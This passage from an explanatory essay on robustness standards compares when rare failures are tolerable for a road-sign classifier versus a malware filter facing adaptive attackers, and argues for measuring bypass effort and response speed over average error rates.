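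Tolerating rare failures is easier to justify for this classifier, provided the engineer measures them per sign and not per frame. The limit on failures should also apply separately to each kind of weather, as in Ahmadi and colleagues' model, which has one distribution for each condition. Otherwise, a low failure rate on clear days could hide a high one in snow. The limit should be stricter for stop signs than for parking signs.

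### A malware filter

For a malware filter, all four conditions count against tolerating rare failures. The attacker chooses the changes and may be able to test them privately on a copy of the filter, with no limit on tries. The attacker can then send a version that gets through to thousands of other computers with the same filter, and a single infection can compromise a company. An advocate of the worst-case standard would therefore give the filter no credit for failing on only a small share of random changes.

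Every available malware filter has failures. Nobody can list all the programs that do the same damage as a known piece of malware, let alone prove that a filter catches them. A filter that stops most known malware is still worth deploying, especially if other defences catch some of what it misses, but the share of inputs it gets wrong is not a measure of security. The engineer would learn more from how long skilled testers take to get past the filter and how quickly the operator can block a version that gets through.

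Worst-case training is still useful for changes the engineer can define, such as adding objects to a PDF file. For other changes, the operator has to rely on responding quickly, since blocking a working version after 10 copies instead of 1,000 can prevent most of the harm.

The relaxed standard does suit the filter's other kind of error, blocking legitimate software. Most developers aren't trying to make their programs look malicious, so the changes between releases are close to random with respect to the filter. If the filter checks 100 million legitimate files a day and wrongly blocks one in a million, about 100 people a day will need a file released. The operator can estimate that rate from ordinary use and decide whether it is acceptable.
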